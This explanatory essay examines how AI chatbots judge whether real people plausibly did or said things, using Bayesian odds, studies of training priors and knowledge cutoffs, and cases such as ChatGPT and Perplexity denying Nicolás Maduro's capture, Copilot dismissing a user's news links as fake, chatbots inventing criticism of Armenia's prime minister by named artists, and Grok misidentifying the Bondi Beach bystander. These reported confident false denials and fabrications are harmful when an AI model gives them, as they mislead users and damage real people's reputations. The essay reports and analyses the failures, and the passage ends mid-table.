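# Should AI systems judge whether a real person would plausibly do something?

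## What a plausibility judgement is and how it can go wrong

A plausibility judgement is a verdict on whether a particular person would do or say something, based on general knowledge of the person rather than evidence about the occasion in question. People make these judgements all the time about friends, colleagues and public figures. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, can make them too, because they learn from vast amounts of text that mentions real people by name. They are usually asked to do so when a user wants to check something, such as whether a startling quotation attributed to a politician is real. The chatbot may look for the original speech. It may also judge whether the quotation sounds like the politician, using what the model has learned about her.

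On the social network X, users put such questions to Grok in public. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 posts from January and February 2026 that asked Grok some version of "is this true?" Of the queries that Grok answered, 89.8% concerned the truth of a stated claim, 5% the authenticity of an image or video, and 4.6% whether someone had really said the quoted words. Because the sample held only one in ten of the matching posts, the last share implies something like 14,000 questions about quotations in two months. Grok usually replied within about a minute. Of its answers, 30.4% pointed to a link or an identifiable source, 59.8% referred vaguely to what reports or searches showed, and 9.8% gave a verdict without any support. A user who gets an answer without a source cannot tell whether it rests on a transcript or on a general impression of the speaker.

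### Three questions in one request

"Is this real?" can mean several different things:

- Is the item authentic? Authenticity is a matter of whether a text, image or recording really comes from, or shows, the person whose name is attached to it.
- Did the act happen? Someone may have done what a report describes even if the photograph beside the report is a fake.
- Is the person credible? Credibility is how far someone's own statements deserve belief.

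The answers can easily differ. A genuine recording can show a minister lying. A politician with a long history of falsehoods can still have said the words attributed to her, and her history does not make the transcript any less accurate. Historians routinely ask who produced a document and whether it has survived intact before they ask whether to believe it. They also check each detail separately, whatever the author's general reputation. Courts go further and restrict the use of a person's character as evidence of what they did.

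In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) showed 601 Americans a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Some saw an authentic speech, and the rest saw one of three deepfakes, which are AI-made videos of a real person saying things the person never said. In the plausible deepfake, Pelosi called for Republicans and Democrats to come closer together. In the two implausible ones, she attacked her own party or praised her opponents. The researchers then asked viewers for their thoughts without mentioning truth or fakery.

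The most common reason for doubting the plausible deepfake was that Pelosi seemed insincere (40.0%), followed at a distance by signs of manipulation (15.6%). Viewers who cited insincerity were questioning credibility, although the video's actual defect was that it wasn't authentic. The most common reasons for doubting the implausible deepfakes were a clash with Pelosi's known positions (47.1%) and an artificial look (41.8%).

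The confusion can also help someone who wants to disown a recording. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, describes how the politician Mubarak Ardol responded to a circulating recording of himself in July 2023 by remarking that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice. Some users replied that a man who says something should be able to stand by it. Across the study, people's reasons for distrust included the source's reputation and how well the story fit their own politics, as well as doubts about the footage. A chatbot that answers "is this real?" without settling which question it is answering can mix these reasons in the same way, while sounding more confident.

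### What a model learns about a person

A prior about a person is what a model expects of a named individual before it is given evidence on the particular claim. The prior is a by-product of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. If a senator's name appears thousands of times near mentions of votes against gun control, associating the name with that position improves the model's predictions.

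To trace this process, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025, *LMEnt*) labelled the people, places and organisations in English Wikipedia and trained 12 small models on the text, so they could look up every passage in which a given name occurred. A model's success on a factual question correlated more closely with the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer than with the subject's popularity among Wikipedia readers. Larger models did better on pairs that appeared together in at least 100 passages, but improved little on rarer ones. The largest model had only a billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to current systems, but the dependence on repeated mention is the finding that matters for judgements about people.

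*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in one open model's training text and finds that a few appear constantly and most appear seldom. How often a country appeared also correlated with its land area (0.62), so a model can guess fairly well which of two countries is larger by picking the more familiar name. Personal names very probably follow a similar pattern. A model judging what a person would do could then rely on familiarity, meaning how much it learned about that person in training, instead of knowledge, and its judgement of a less-documented person would be based on almost no information.

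A prior also has a date. A model's knowledge cutoff is the point after which its training data contains little or nothing. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, looked for these points by asking models 1,713 questions about news events and noting when the answers suddenly got worse. The results were messier than a single date suggests:

- Grok-4's knowledge held up until late 2024, in line with its developer's stated cutoff of November 2024. Asked directly, the model gave November 2023.
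- Claude Sonnet 4 had a stated cutoff of January 2025, but its answers began to thin out in February 2023.
- GPT-OSS-120B had a stated cutoff of July 2024. Its answers fell away after September 2023, and the model itself gave September 2021.

GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32.2% of the questions about the period after its measured cutoff and attempted the rest. Models with old cutoffs also remain in use after newer ones are released. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (November 2026) tests GPT-5, whose reported cutoff is September 2024. In two years a politician can change party, leave office or die. A model without a search tool cannot learn of such changes and may treat a true report as a fabrication, as several chatbots did when they denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela.

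### The arithmetic

How much should a prior count? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets it out in several forms, of which the one in odds is the easiest to use:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The probability of a claim equals its odds divided by one plus its odds.

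Even odds, 1 to 1, are a reasonable starting point for the startling quotation. Wack and Warren found that Grok judged 51.4% of doubted posts true, out of the 19,042 it judged either true or false. This figure relies on Grok's own judgement, although a second AI system, from Perplexity, agreed with about four in five of a sample of its verdicts. The figure also covers doubted posts in general, not only quotations.

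The evidence is that the quotation is out of character. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the politician's genuine quotations are out of character and 10% of forged ones are. The likelihood ratio is 2/10, or 0.2. The odds that the quotation is authentic fall from 1:1 to 0.2:1, which lowers the probability from 50% to 17%.

If forgers take more care and only 1% of their inventions are out of character, the ratio becomes 2/1, or 2, and the probability rises to 67%. This change comes only from the forgers' habits, since the politician and the words are the same.

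| Out of character among genuine quotations | Out of character among forgeries | Likelihood ratio | Probability of authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.2 | 17% |
| 2% | 2% | 1 | 50% |
| 2% | 1% | 2 | 67% |

By the same numbers, the fact that a quotation sounds exactly like the person is almost no evidence that it is authentic. In the first row, 98% of genuine quotations and 90% of forgeries are in character. That is a ratio of about 1.09, so being in character raises the probability that a quotation is genuine from 50% to 52%. In the last row, the probability falls just below 50%.

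Good direct evidence should make the prior nearly irrelevant. Suppose an official recording of the speech turns up with the words in it, and that such a recording is 1,000 times more likely to exist if the politician said them than if she did not. Even in the first case, the odds rise from 0.2 to 200, which is a probability of 99.5%. In the case of the careful forgers, the probability is 99.95%. The dispute about character, which made the difference between 17% and 67%, now changes the probability by less than half a percentage point.

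To justify a ratio of 1,000, an item needs provenance, a traceable record of where it came from and how it was changed. An anonymous clip might justify a ratio of 3, which raises the 17% only to 38%. Ten accounts that repost one clip still supply only one piece of evidence, so multiplying their ratios together would be a mistake.

The starting odds are also questionable. Professional fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, and they mostly choose false ones. In the data that Wack and Warren analysed, only 8% of their verdicts were "true". A model that started from 8% would put the probability that the out-of-character quotation is genuine at under 2%, and the official recording would raise it to about 95%. Selection also affects the assumption that 2% of genuine remarks are this out of character. Genuine remarks probably spread because they are surprising, so the ones users ask about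 will be out of character more often than a politician's ordinary remarks are. If the true share were 6%, the probability in the careless-forger case would be 38%, not 17%.

A model's failure to recognise a quotation is weak evidence that the quotation is fake. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models could identify the sources of thousands of quotations from memory. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, among the strongest, identified about 25% to 27% on one of the two test sets, and several others stayed under 10%. Suppose a model can identify 26% of a politician's genuine quotations and, generously, never credits her with an invented one. Its failure to attribute a quotation to her then has a likelihood ratio of 0.74, which lowers the probability that the quotation is genuine from 50% to only 43%.

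It is less clear that models give evidence the weight it deserves. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures how far models shift after reading the same 16 items of scientific evidence. On average, the odds of the right answer rose by a factor of about 2.7 for one version of Qwen3 and about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. Small shifts may be correct where evidence is weak, and scientific evidence differs from gossip about politicians, but the shifts varied widely even though the models read the same material.

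Gottesman and colleagues ran a test closer to the problem of a strong prior. They gave models a false statement such as "The capital of France is Rome" and checked whether the models would then complete the sentence with "Rome". The models were least likely to adopt the new answer when training had strongly associated the subject with the original one. This resistance is useful when the new statement is false, but with a true report of surprising conduct by a very famous person, it would produce a false denial, in which the model tells a user that a real act or statement did not happen or is fake.

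A search tool does not guarantee that a model will find the right evidence, either. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) argues that models need evidence selected for them even when they can reason and search the web.

### What forgers do, and what embarrasses them

Forgers who want to be believed have good reason to keep the speaker in character, and a script that does so can pass a plausibility check. In the Pelosi experiment, 69.6% of viewers accepted the plausible deepfake as authentic and honest, against 38.5% for the implausible ones. An earlier experiment with 829 participants, *They would never say anything like this!* (2024), found that people were more likely to doubt a forged speech because its content was far from reality than because of technical glitches. They still had trouble telling the deepfake from a related authentic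 video.

Some forgers, though, don't want to be believed. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* distinguishes "glowfakes", which flatter a candidate with realistic scenes that never took place, from "foefakes", which attack an opponent with obvious fiction. BuzzFeed's well-known video of a synthetic Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump was openly a demonstration, and in it the synthetic Obama says he would never say these things in a public address. Such fakes raise the share of forgeries that are out of character. They also lose their context when someone cuts the explanation and reposts the rest. The forgeries that reach a chatbot therefore include both those meant to be believed and those that aren't, and when the mixture changes, a likelihood ratio that once counted against authenticity can start to count in its favour.

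Historians have long reasoned in that favourable direction. New Testament scholars use the criterion of embarrassment, which holds that an account is more likely to be true if it embarrasses the people who passed it on, since they had no motive to invent it. The standard example is the crucifixion of Jesus. Romans regarded crucifixion as the most shameful way to die, so early Christians are unlikely to have made it up about the man they revered. Awkward details like this are rare in true reports but somewhat rarer in inventions, so the ratio in the formula is above 1.

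The criterion depends on the interests of whoever passes the story on. A damaging quotation on a politician's own website is likely to be genuine, because her staff had every reason to leave it out. The same quotation on an opponent's account lacks this evidence, because it doesn't embarrass the person who posted it. A model that judges only whether the words suit the speaker misses the interests of the source, which are often more useful to know.

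Patheos' *Criticism of Criteria* accepts the method as a guide to probability but points out that nobody can apply it without evidence of what people found embarrassing at the time. Even where the method works, it shows only that the story did not begin with the author who recorded it. An essay on the website The Bible and Interpretation raises what it calls the "Threshold Problem" of how many such criteria a detail must meet and whether they all carry the same weight. In principle, the odds formula solves this by giving each item a ratio and multiplying the ratios. But someone still has to supply them, and for most real people no one has counted how often they say surprising things, let alone how often forgers attribute such things to them.

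### What it costs

The most obvious problem is that the judgement can be wrong in either direction. An AI system can wrongly tell a user that an invented act or statement is real, and the harm may persist after a correction. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports a study in which deepfakes lowered support for the politicians they depicted and fact-checks failed to undo all of the harm. The system can also wrongly deny something a person really did, which can protect that person and reinforce people's existing tendency to doubt true reports. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news.

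Reputational entrenchment is a slower loop in which a person's past reputation shapes new verdicts, which then feed that reputation. An old accusation makes a new one seem more likely, a chatbot repeats the new one, and the repetition ends up in later models' training data. AI-written reference works could speed this up. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes, and finds that Grokipedia's entries on the British prime minister Keir Starmer and the US congresswoman Pramila Jayapal give more prominence to alleged controversies. The paper presents this as anecdotal and leaves open whether the pattern holds more widely. If it does, a model trained on such pages could rate bad behaviour by a politician as more plausible even though the politician's behaviour had not changed.

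The harms also fall unevenly. Fame explains some of the difference, since models have more information about people who are mentioned more often, but it does not explain all of it. Berman and colleagues matched authors by the number of Google results for their names and still found that every model they tested credited white men correctly more often than white women, Black men or Black women. For GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the gap was about 10%. The study tested credit for quotations, not accusations, but a model that is less able to connect people with what they have said also has less information for judging whether a quotation attributed to them is false.

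The remaining harm is intrusion, which does not require a mistake and is arguably worse when the model describes the person accurately. To say whether a private person would do something, a model has to piece together a picture of them from scattered information, and it may fill the gaps with guesses about health, money, politics or sex. A user who asks whether a neighbour seems the type to drink and drive gets a character sketch that the neighbour never agreed to and will probably never see.

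## Chatbots that denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro

In the early hours of 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine WIRED asked four chatbots, "Why did the U.S. invade Venezuela and capture its leader Nicolás Maduro?" According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes WIRED's article at length, the magazine used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because those are what most people use. The fourth chatbot was Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers.

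"That didn't happen," ChatGPT replied, adding that Maduro was still in power. It said the user was probably mixing up real events with dramatic accounts of them, and that the confusion could come from sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or sanctions and criminal charges that people had mistaken for military action. The user was right, and ChatGPT had invented this explanation. The conversation consisted of a single question, so ChatGPT had no information about what the user had read.

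Perplexity also rejected the premise, replying that no credible reporting or official records supported it, that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025", and that any sensational claims the user had seen were probably misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Gary Marcus noted that Claude and Google's chatbot had not gotten the story wrong.

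Some of the images people saw that day were fake. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* traced some viral photographs of Maduro under armed guard at an airfield to Google's AI tools. The US government had confirmed the capture but had not yet released an official picture of him in custody. PolitiFact examined another image, of soldiers in fatigues leading Maduro away, which an X user said he had made with AI. The agents beside Maduro in authentic pictures released later weren't in fatigues, so the fake probably looked more like what people expect of a military raid. A chatbot could have correctly told users that these images were fake and that the capture had happened.

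### The same question two days later

WIRED described the wrong answers as expected behaviour, because a model has no training data from after its knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research group at Columbia University, disagreed. On 5 January it put WIRED's question to ChatGPT again, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) sets out the Tow Center's reasoning: OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff was the same both times, and the difference must be whether ChatGPT searched.

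Chatbots with a search tool don't use it for every question, because searching takes computing power and makes the user wait. An automated router decides when to search, based on the prompt and the conversation. The companies don't publish how their routers work. The Tow Center thinks ChatGPT's router decided inconsistently, perhaps because it treated a question about that morning's news as one the model could answer from memory.

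Comments from Slashdot readers support this. Several wrote that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were all answering the question correctly by the afternoon of 3 January. These are casual, anonymous reports, but they shorten the interval from two days to a few hours, which makes retraining even less likely.

The rerun can't show why the router behaved differently. By 5 January the capture was the biggest story in the world, and OpenAI may have adjusted something after the bad publicity. The difference could also have been chance. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and in a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent from day to day. WIRED's test and the Tow Center's rerun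 show that ChatGPT could fail or succeed, but not how often it did each.

The Tow Center also objected to the tone of the denials, which could persuade users that somebody had manipulated them. It conceded that Perplexity's answer was technically accurate because of the words "as of late 2025". That seems generous, since the date qualifies only the statement that Maduro remained president, not the denial of an invasion.

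### Stale knowledge, no search or a stubborn prior

A false denial like ChatGPT's can have at least three causes, and they call for different repairs:

- Stale knowledge: the model's training text ended before the event.
- No search: the chatbot could have looked the event up and didn't.
- A stubborn prior: the chatbot received good evidence of the event and rejected it because the event seemed too unlikely.

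Outdated training data certainly contributed to the false denials, but it can't explain why the four chatbots differed. None had trained on an event a few hours old, and two still got it right.

Outdated knowledge doesn't justify a denial either. Pęzik and colleagues built their test of knowledge cutoffs from events that nobody could have answered questions about before the news reported them, and Maduro's capture was such an event. A model with a September 2024 knowledge cutoff will have no record of a capture in January 2026, whether or not it happened, so the missing record has a likelihood ratio of 1 in the odds formula. The model can reasonably call such captures rare, but it has no grounds for ruling this one out. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid confirming or denying such events when it can't search.

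The user's question was some evidence that the capture had happened. Suppose the prior odds of a capture at some point in those sixteen months were 1 to 500, and that people are 500 times as likely to ask why the US captured Maduro if it has captured him as if it hasn't. The question would then raise the odds to even. Both numbers are invented, but a chatbot has good reason to search when a question assumes that a startling event happened.

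The best-supported explanation for ChatGPT's denial is that it did not run a search, but this is still an inference, because only OpenAI can see whether one ran on the morning of 3 January. Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that something in the wording or context led Perplexity to use less computing power on the question, so the answer could be based on old data.

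If the flag was a reaction to the content of the question, the system judged plausibility before it searched, and that judgement weakened the search. A system built this way would check true reports least carefully when they were most surprising. Dwyer's phrase could equally refer to patterns typical of spam or abuse, in which case the flag had nothing to do with Maduro. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

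*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a fact-checking system whose visible steps show how both kinds of failure can occur. One language model examines a video's content, and another searches the web for evidence. The content model labeled a video of a real construction accident fake because it rated the injury, an impalement on a steel reinforcing bar, "highly improbable". The search model treated a lack of evidence as proof that a story was false, and stopped searching too early. A failed search can be good evidence against a story when the event would have left obvious traces, as the capture of a president does within minutes, but a local accident may leave none that a search engine finds.

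A low prior should lead a model to call an event unlikely, not to deny that it happened, but models may not distinguish the two well. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether language models give higher probability to improbable events than to impossible ones. Performance dropped significantly when the possible event was unusual or when the impossible one was described in words that suited the context. The models seemed to rely on how typical a sentence sounded. The experiment measured the probabilities of sentences, so it offers only suggestive evidence about a chatbot's considered answer to a question.

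### When the user supplies the evidence

WIRED gave the chatbots only a question, so its test couldn't show whether they would keep a prior belief despite good evidence. Testing that requires giving a chatbot such evidence and seeing whether it changes its answer.

Steven Coleman (2026) describes such an attempt in *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 2 May, four months after the raid. He wrote that Copilot had called the capture fake news. He gave it links and screenshots of stories from the New York Times and the Pentagon, and it replied that the sites weren't real. When he mentioned the thousands of other reports, it denied that they existed. He then pasted in Claude's account of the capture, and Copilot replied that the text came from a model "generating fictional or hallucinated content that looks like news".

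This is one person's account. Coleman quoted only one of Copilot's replies in full and didn't say which version he had used. Copilot may have been unable to open the links, in which case it rejected web addresses and pictures rather than the articles. The only answer on the forum came from another Microsoft AI system, which suggested content filters and rules about trusted sources as possible explanations. It gave no sign of having access to Coleman's conversation.

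If Coleman reported it accurately, Copilot treated an outdated fact as a reason to doubt an authentic page. It objected that the Department of Defense is not now called the Department of War, a name the Trump administration had adopted in September 2025. The longer a model has been out of date, the more unfamiliar details a genuine document will contain, and the more it will look like a forgery when the model checks it against memory. Outdated knowledge and a strong prior can reinforce each other in this way.

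*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long argument in which ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture. This anecdote and Coleman's show that people had such conversations months after the event, but not how common they were.

Chatbots had similar trouble with changes of office before Maduro's capture. DW reported that a study by 22 public broadcasters, including DW itself, found that four leading chatbots misrepresented news content 45% of the time. Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News* cites an example from the study in which the chatbots still named Francis as pope some time after the election of Pope Leo. Copilot did so in a reply that also mentioned Francis's death.

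In November 2025, the Canadian news site rdnewsnow carried a fact-check about Grok, which had denied that Mark Carney was prime minister of Canada months after he took office. Grok corrected itself after several prompts from users. That is a better outcome than Coleman's, but it doesn't show that Grok weighed the evidence properly. It may simply have been responding to the complaints, since models also give way to people who are wrong. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested models over three turns of argument. After sustained misleading arguments, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model and the most robust one tested, kept its correct answer to knowledge questions in only 27.3% of cases. On safety questions, the same model was slow to accept valid corrections.

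### Measuring how far evidence moves a model

Researchers can study this conflict between learned knowledge and supplied evidence more systematically by placing a statement before a question and measuring how much the answer changes. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) starts with an example in which a model is told that Harry hugged Voldemort, then asked how friendly Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort are. The hug should have little effect on the answer because the model has learned that they are enemies. A statement that Susie hugged Alia should have more effect because the model has almost no other information about their relationship.

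They define two scores. The persuasion score measures how much one piece of context changes a model's answers to one question. If c is the context, e the person or thing in question, q(e) the question about it and a a possible answer, then

persuasion(c, q(e)) = Σₐ p(a | c, q(e)) × log [ p(a | c, q(e)) / p(a | q(e)) ]

The first probability is the probability of an answer after the model has read this particular context. The probability in the denominator is the baseline, an average over all the contexts the model might have received. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the context makes no difference.

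Suppose the baseline probability of the answer "captured" is 5%, and a news story raises it to 60%. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.95), or about 1.14. A story that raised the probability only to 10% would score 0.02.

The susceptibility score belongs to the question about a person or thing, and is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by how probable each context is:

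susceptibility(q(e)) = Σ꜀ p(c) × persuasion(c, q(e))

A low score means that the model gives much the same answer whatever it reads beforehand, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as "capital of" or "official language of", from YAGO, a large database of facts. Each relation had 100 entities (people, places or other named things), half of them real, such as Adele, and half invented by GPT-4, such as "Udo König". Each relation also had 600 contexts, divided equally between plain statements, emphatic ones beginning with words like "Definitely", and negations. The researchers tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models whose training text anyone can search, on two open and two yes–no questions about each entity.

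They looked most closely at the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its answers about familiar, real entities were significantly less susceptible than its answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions, and for 61 with yes–no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed no significant difference. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when the entity and the answer had often appeared close together in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Susceptibility ranged from low to very high for rarely mentioned entities, but was seldom high for the most familiar ones.

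Emphatic wording made statements more persuasive mainly for yes–no questions, which would include asking whether a reported event involving a public figure happened. In a smaller test, the model's answers about famous pairs of enemies were less susceptible to such statements than its answers about famous pairs of friends.

The Pythia models were small, had no search tool, and were given one-sentence template statements instead of news reports. To save computing time, the researchers measured only the next fragment of text, not a whole answer. The persuasion score also worked less well for yes–no questions. Contexts that persuaded the model had significantly higher scores for 59% of the relations with open questions, but only 34% with yes–no questions.

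The score has a built-in limitation too, because it measures the size of a change without its direction. If a model starts at 50%, a story that raises the probability of "captured" to 90% and one that lowers it to 10% both score 0.37. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, therefore introduced the targeted persuasion score, which measures movement towards a chosen answer:

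targeted persuasion = W(answers without the context, target) − W(answers with the context, target)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement of probability between answers that turns one distribution into another. Each movement is measured as the amount of probability multiplied by the distance it moves. The researcher sets the distances between answers, so a film rating of 7 can count as closer to 9 than a rating of 3 does. In the simplest version, the score is the probability of the target answer with the context minus its probability without it. The two stories above then score +0.4 and −0.4.

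Nguyen and colleagues tested the score on Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, with false statements about countries' official languages. Some statements substantially raised the probability of the false answer without making it the model's first choice. A true report could likewise raise the probability a model assigns to Maduro's capture from 5% to 45%, and the user would still read that it didn't happen. The user couldn't tell from that answer whether the report had almost changed it or had no effect.

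Another of their experiments used invented film reviews. A few negative reviews moved the model's rating more than a few positive ones did, but the difference disappeared as the number of reviews grew. Film ratings are very different from reputations, but somebody should run the same test with accusations against real people and praise for them.

Later models follow supplied statements much more readily than the Maduro denials suggest. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, each preceded by a false statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time. When the models first gave their own answer and then received the false statement as coming from a new source that disagreed, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

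In that second version, all five models were less likely to abandon well-known facts. Each time the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article rose by a factor of about 2.7, the odds that a model would follow the false statement fell by 31% to 40%, or roughly 60% to 70% for a tenfold rise. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick followed 84.6% of the false statements about the most obscure subjects and 53.8% of those about the most popular. Du and colleagues' finding about familiarity therefore seems to hold for newer models, at least once a model has committed to an answer.

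But fame may not be the strongest influence. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that these traits predicted resistance better than popularity did. Users would want the reverse, since changeable facts are the most likely to need updating. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but his questions concerned stable facts, such as who directed a film. Who governs Venezuela is a fact that can change, has been disputed since the 2024 election, and involves a very famous man.

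Copilot's behaviour partly fits this pattern. It had already denied the capture when Coleman sent the links, much as the models in the second version had already answered. But Claude and GPT-5.5 still accepted a single unsupported false sentence about 85% of the time, and even Llama did so more often than not on the most popular subjects. Coleman reported sending several items from major sources, so an ordinary tendency to stick to an earlier answer probably isn't enough to explain his experience. Hidden instructions could have contributed. When Jeripity Venkata told models to answer from their own knowledge, the share that followed the false statement dropped to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. A simpler explanation would be that Copilot couldn't open the links.

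All the statements in that experiment were false, so a model gave a wrong answer whenever it followed one. A tendency to accept supplied text would have corrected ChatGPT's error about Maduro, but it also leads models to accept forgeries.

### The opposite error

In March 2026, videos spread on social media in which the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth appeared to criticise Nikol Pashinyan, the prime minister of Armenia. The Armenian news outlet CivilNet established that the videos were fakes made from genuine footage. Months later, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude whether internationally renowned artists had criticised Pashinyan. They asked in Armenian, Russian and English, twice in each language, each time in a new chat. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reports that the chatbots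 answered yes in 11 of the 24 replies.

Some replies named people. Claude, answering in Russian, called Serj Tankian, the Armenian-American singer of System of a Down, the most telling example. Gemini named the musician Arto Tunçboyacıyan and the actress Sati Spivakova. The reporters searched for criticism of Pashinyan by any of the three and found none.

A failed search doesn't prove that no such statement exists, and it would be very hard to establish that no famous artist has ever criticised a prime minister. Tankian has been outspoken about politics for decades. But the chatbots offered no statement that anyone could check, and a person's general outspokenness can't replace one.

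Hovhannisyan and colleagues connect the answers with "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with propaganda so that language models will absorb it. That could explain why the chatbots answered yes, but it explains the names less well. The fakes that CivilNet had exposed showed Mustaine and Filth, who have no obvious connection with Armenia, while the chatbots named three artists of Armenian origin. The chatbots may have taken a false general claim from the web and added people who seemed likely to fit it. If so, they judged what was plausible without any user asking them to, and attached an invented political position to real people. The names could instead have come from a page the reporters didn't find.

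The claim about artists was one of seven false narratives in CivilNet's test, which collected 504 replies from the chatbots' free versions. Neutral questions produced outright propaganda in 7.2% of cases, and 11 of those 12 replies were about the artists. Leading questions, which assumed that the false claim was true, produced it in 4.2%. When the reporters told the chatbots to write in a role such as pro-Russian analyst, the figure rose to 53.3%. The reporters suggest that models recognise a false premise more easily when it is stated openly, and that a neutral question gives no such warning.

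The same wariness may have contributed to the Maduro denials. WIRED's question also took a startling event for granted, just as a leading question built on a false claim does. A model that has learned to reject such premises without checking them will do well on CivilNet's leading questions, but it will also deny a real raid on the morning it happens. This explanation is possible but not demonstrated, because the difference between 4.2% and 7.2% is small and depends largely on one narrative.

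The problem extends beyond Armenia. When Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, several replied with misinformation, on subjects including AI-generated images, wars and royal fall-outs. Some still did so after Full Fact had published its own checks of the same claims, and an accurate correction online doesn't help if the chatbot retrieves something else.

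Perplexity has both accepted a false story and rejected a true one. In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested the leading chatbots on false claims from the news. The chatbots had often declined to answer a year earlier but no longer did, and 35% of their answers were wrong. One claim, from a Russian influence operation, was that Igor Grosu, the president of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The Decoder reported that Perplexity presented the invented remark as fact and cited social media posts. It would be odd for a politician to insult voters in public, so considering plausibility might have prompted Perplexity to search for the original speech. Five months later, Perplexity told WIRED that the capture of Maduro was probably misinformation. Making it more sceptical in general would have helped with the Grosu claim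 but not with Maduro's capture, because it lacked that morning's news.

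## The Bondi Beach bystander whom Grok misidentified

Chatbots had years of text about Nicolás Maduro to draw on, but had almost certainly learned nothing about Ahmed al Ahmed, a Sydney shopkeeper who had moved to Australia from Syria in 2006. On the evening of 14 December 2025, two gunmen opened fire on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach and killed 15 people. An onlooker's video, described in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025), shows Ahmed leaving his hiding place behind a parked car, tackling one of the gunmen from behind, taking his gun and pointing it at him. The gunman then retreats towards a footbridge where the second attacker is standing. Ahmed was in hospital with bullet wounds when people began asking Grok about him.

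### What Grok told users

Some users asked Grok whether the video was genuine. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* reproduces a reply in which Grok called it "an old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree" and said he might have been trimming the tree. Grok added that searches had found no verified location, date or injuries, and that the video might be staged. An AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, lists two similar errors. Grok said a photograph of Ahmed showed an Israeli whom Hamas had held hostage for more than 700 days, citing outlets such as CNN. It also said another scene from the attack showed Cyclone Alfred, a storm from earlier in the year.

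Meanwhile, somebody had invented a different hero, a 43-year-old IT professional named Edward Crabtree. A website called The Daily, whose address resembled that of the real Australian outlet The Daily Aus, published an "exclusive interview" with him from his hospital bed. An anonymous buyer had registered the site's address that same day. The times below are in Sydney time and come from Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) and from Indicator, a publication about online deception.

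| Time | Event |
|---|---|
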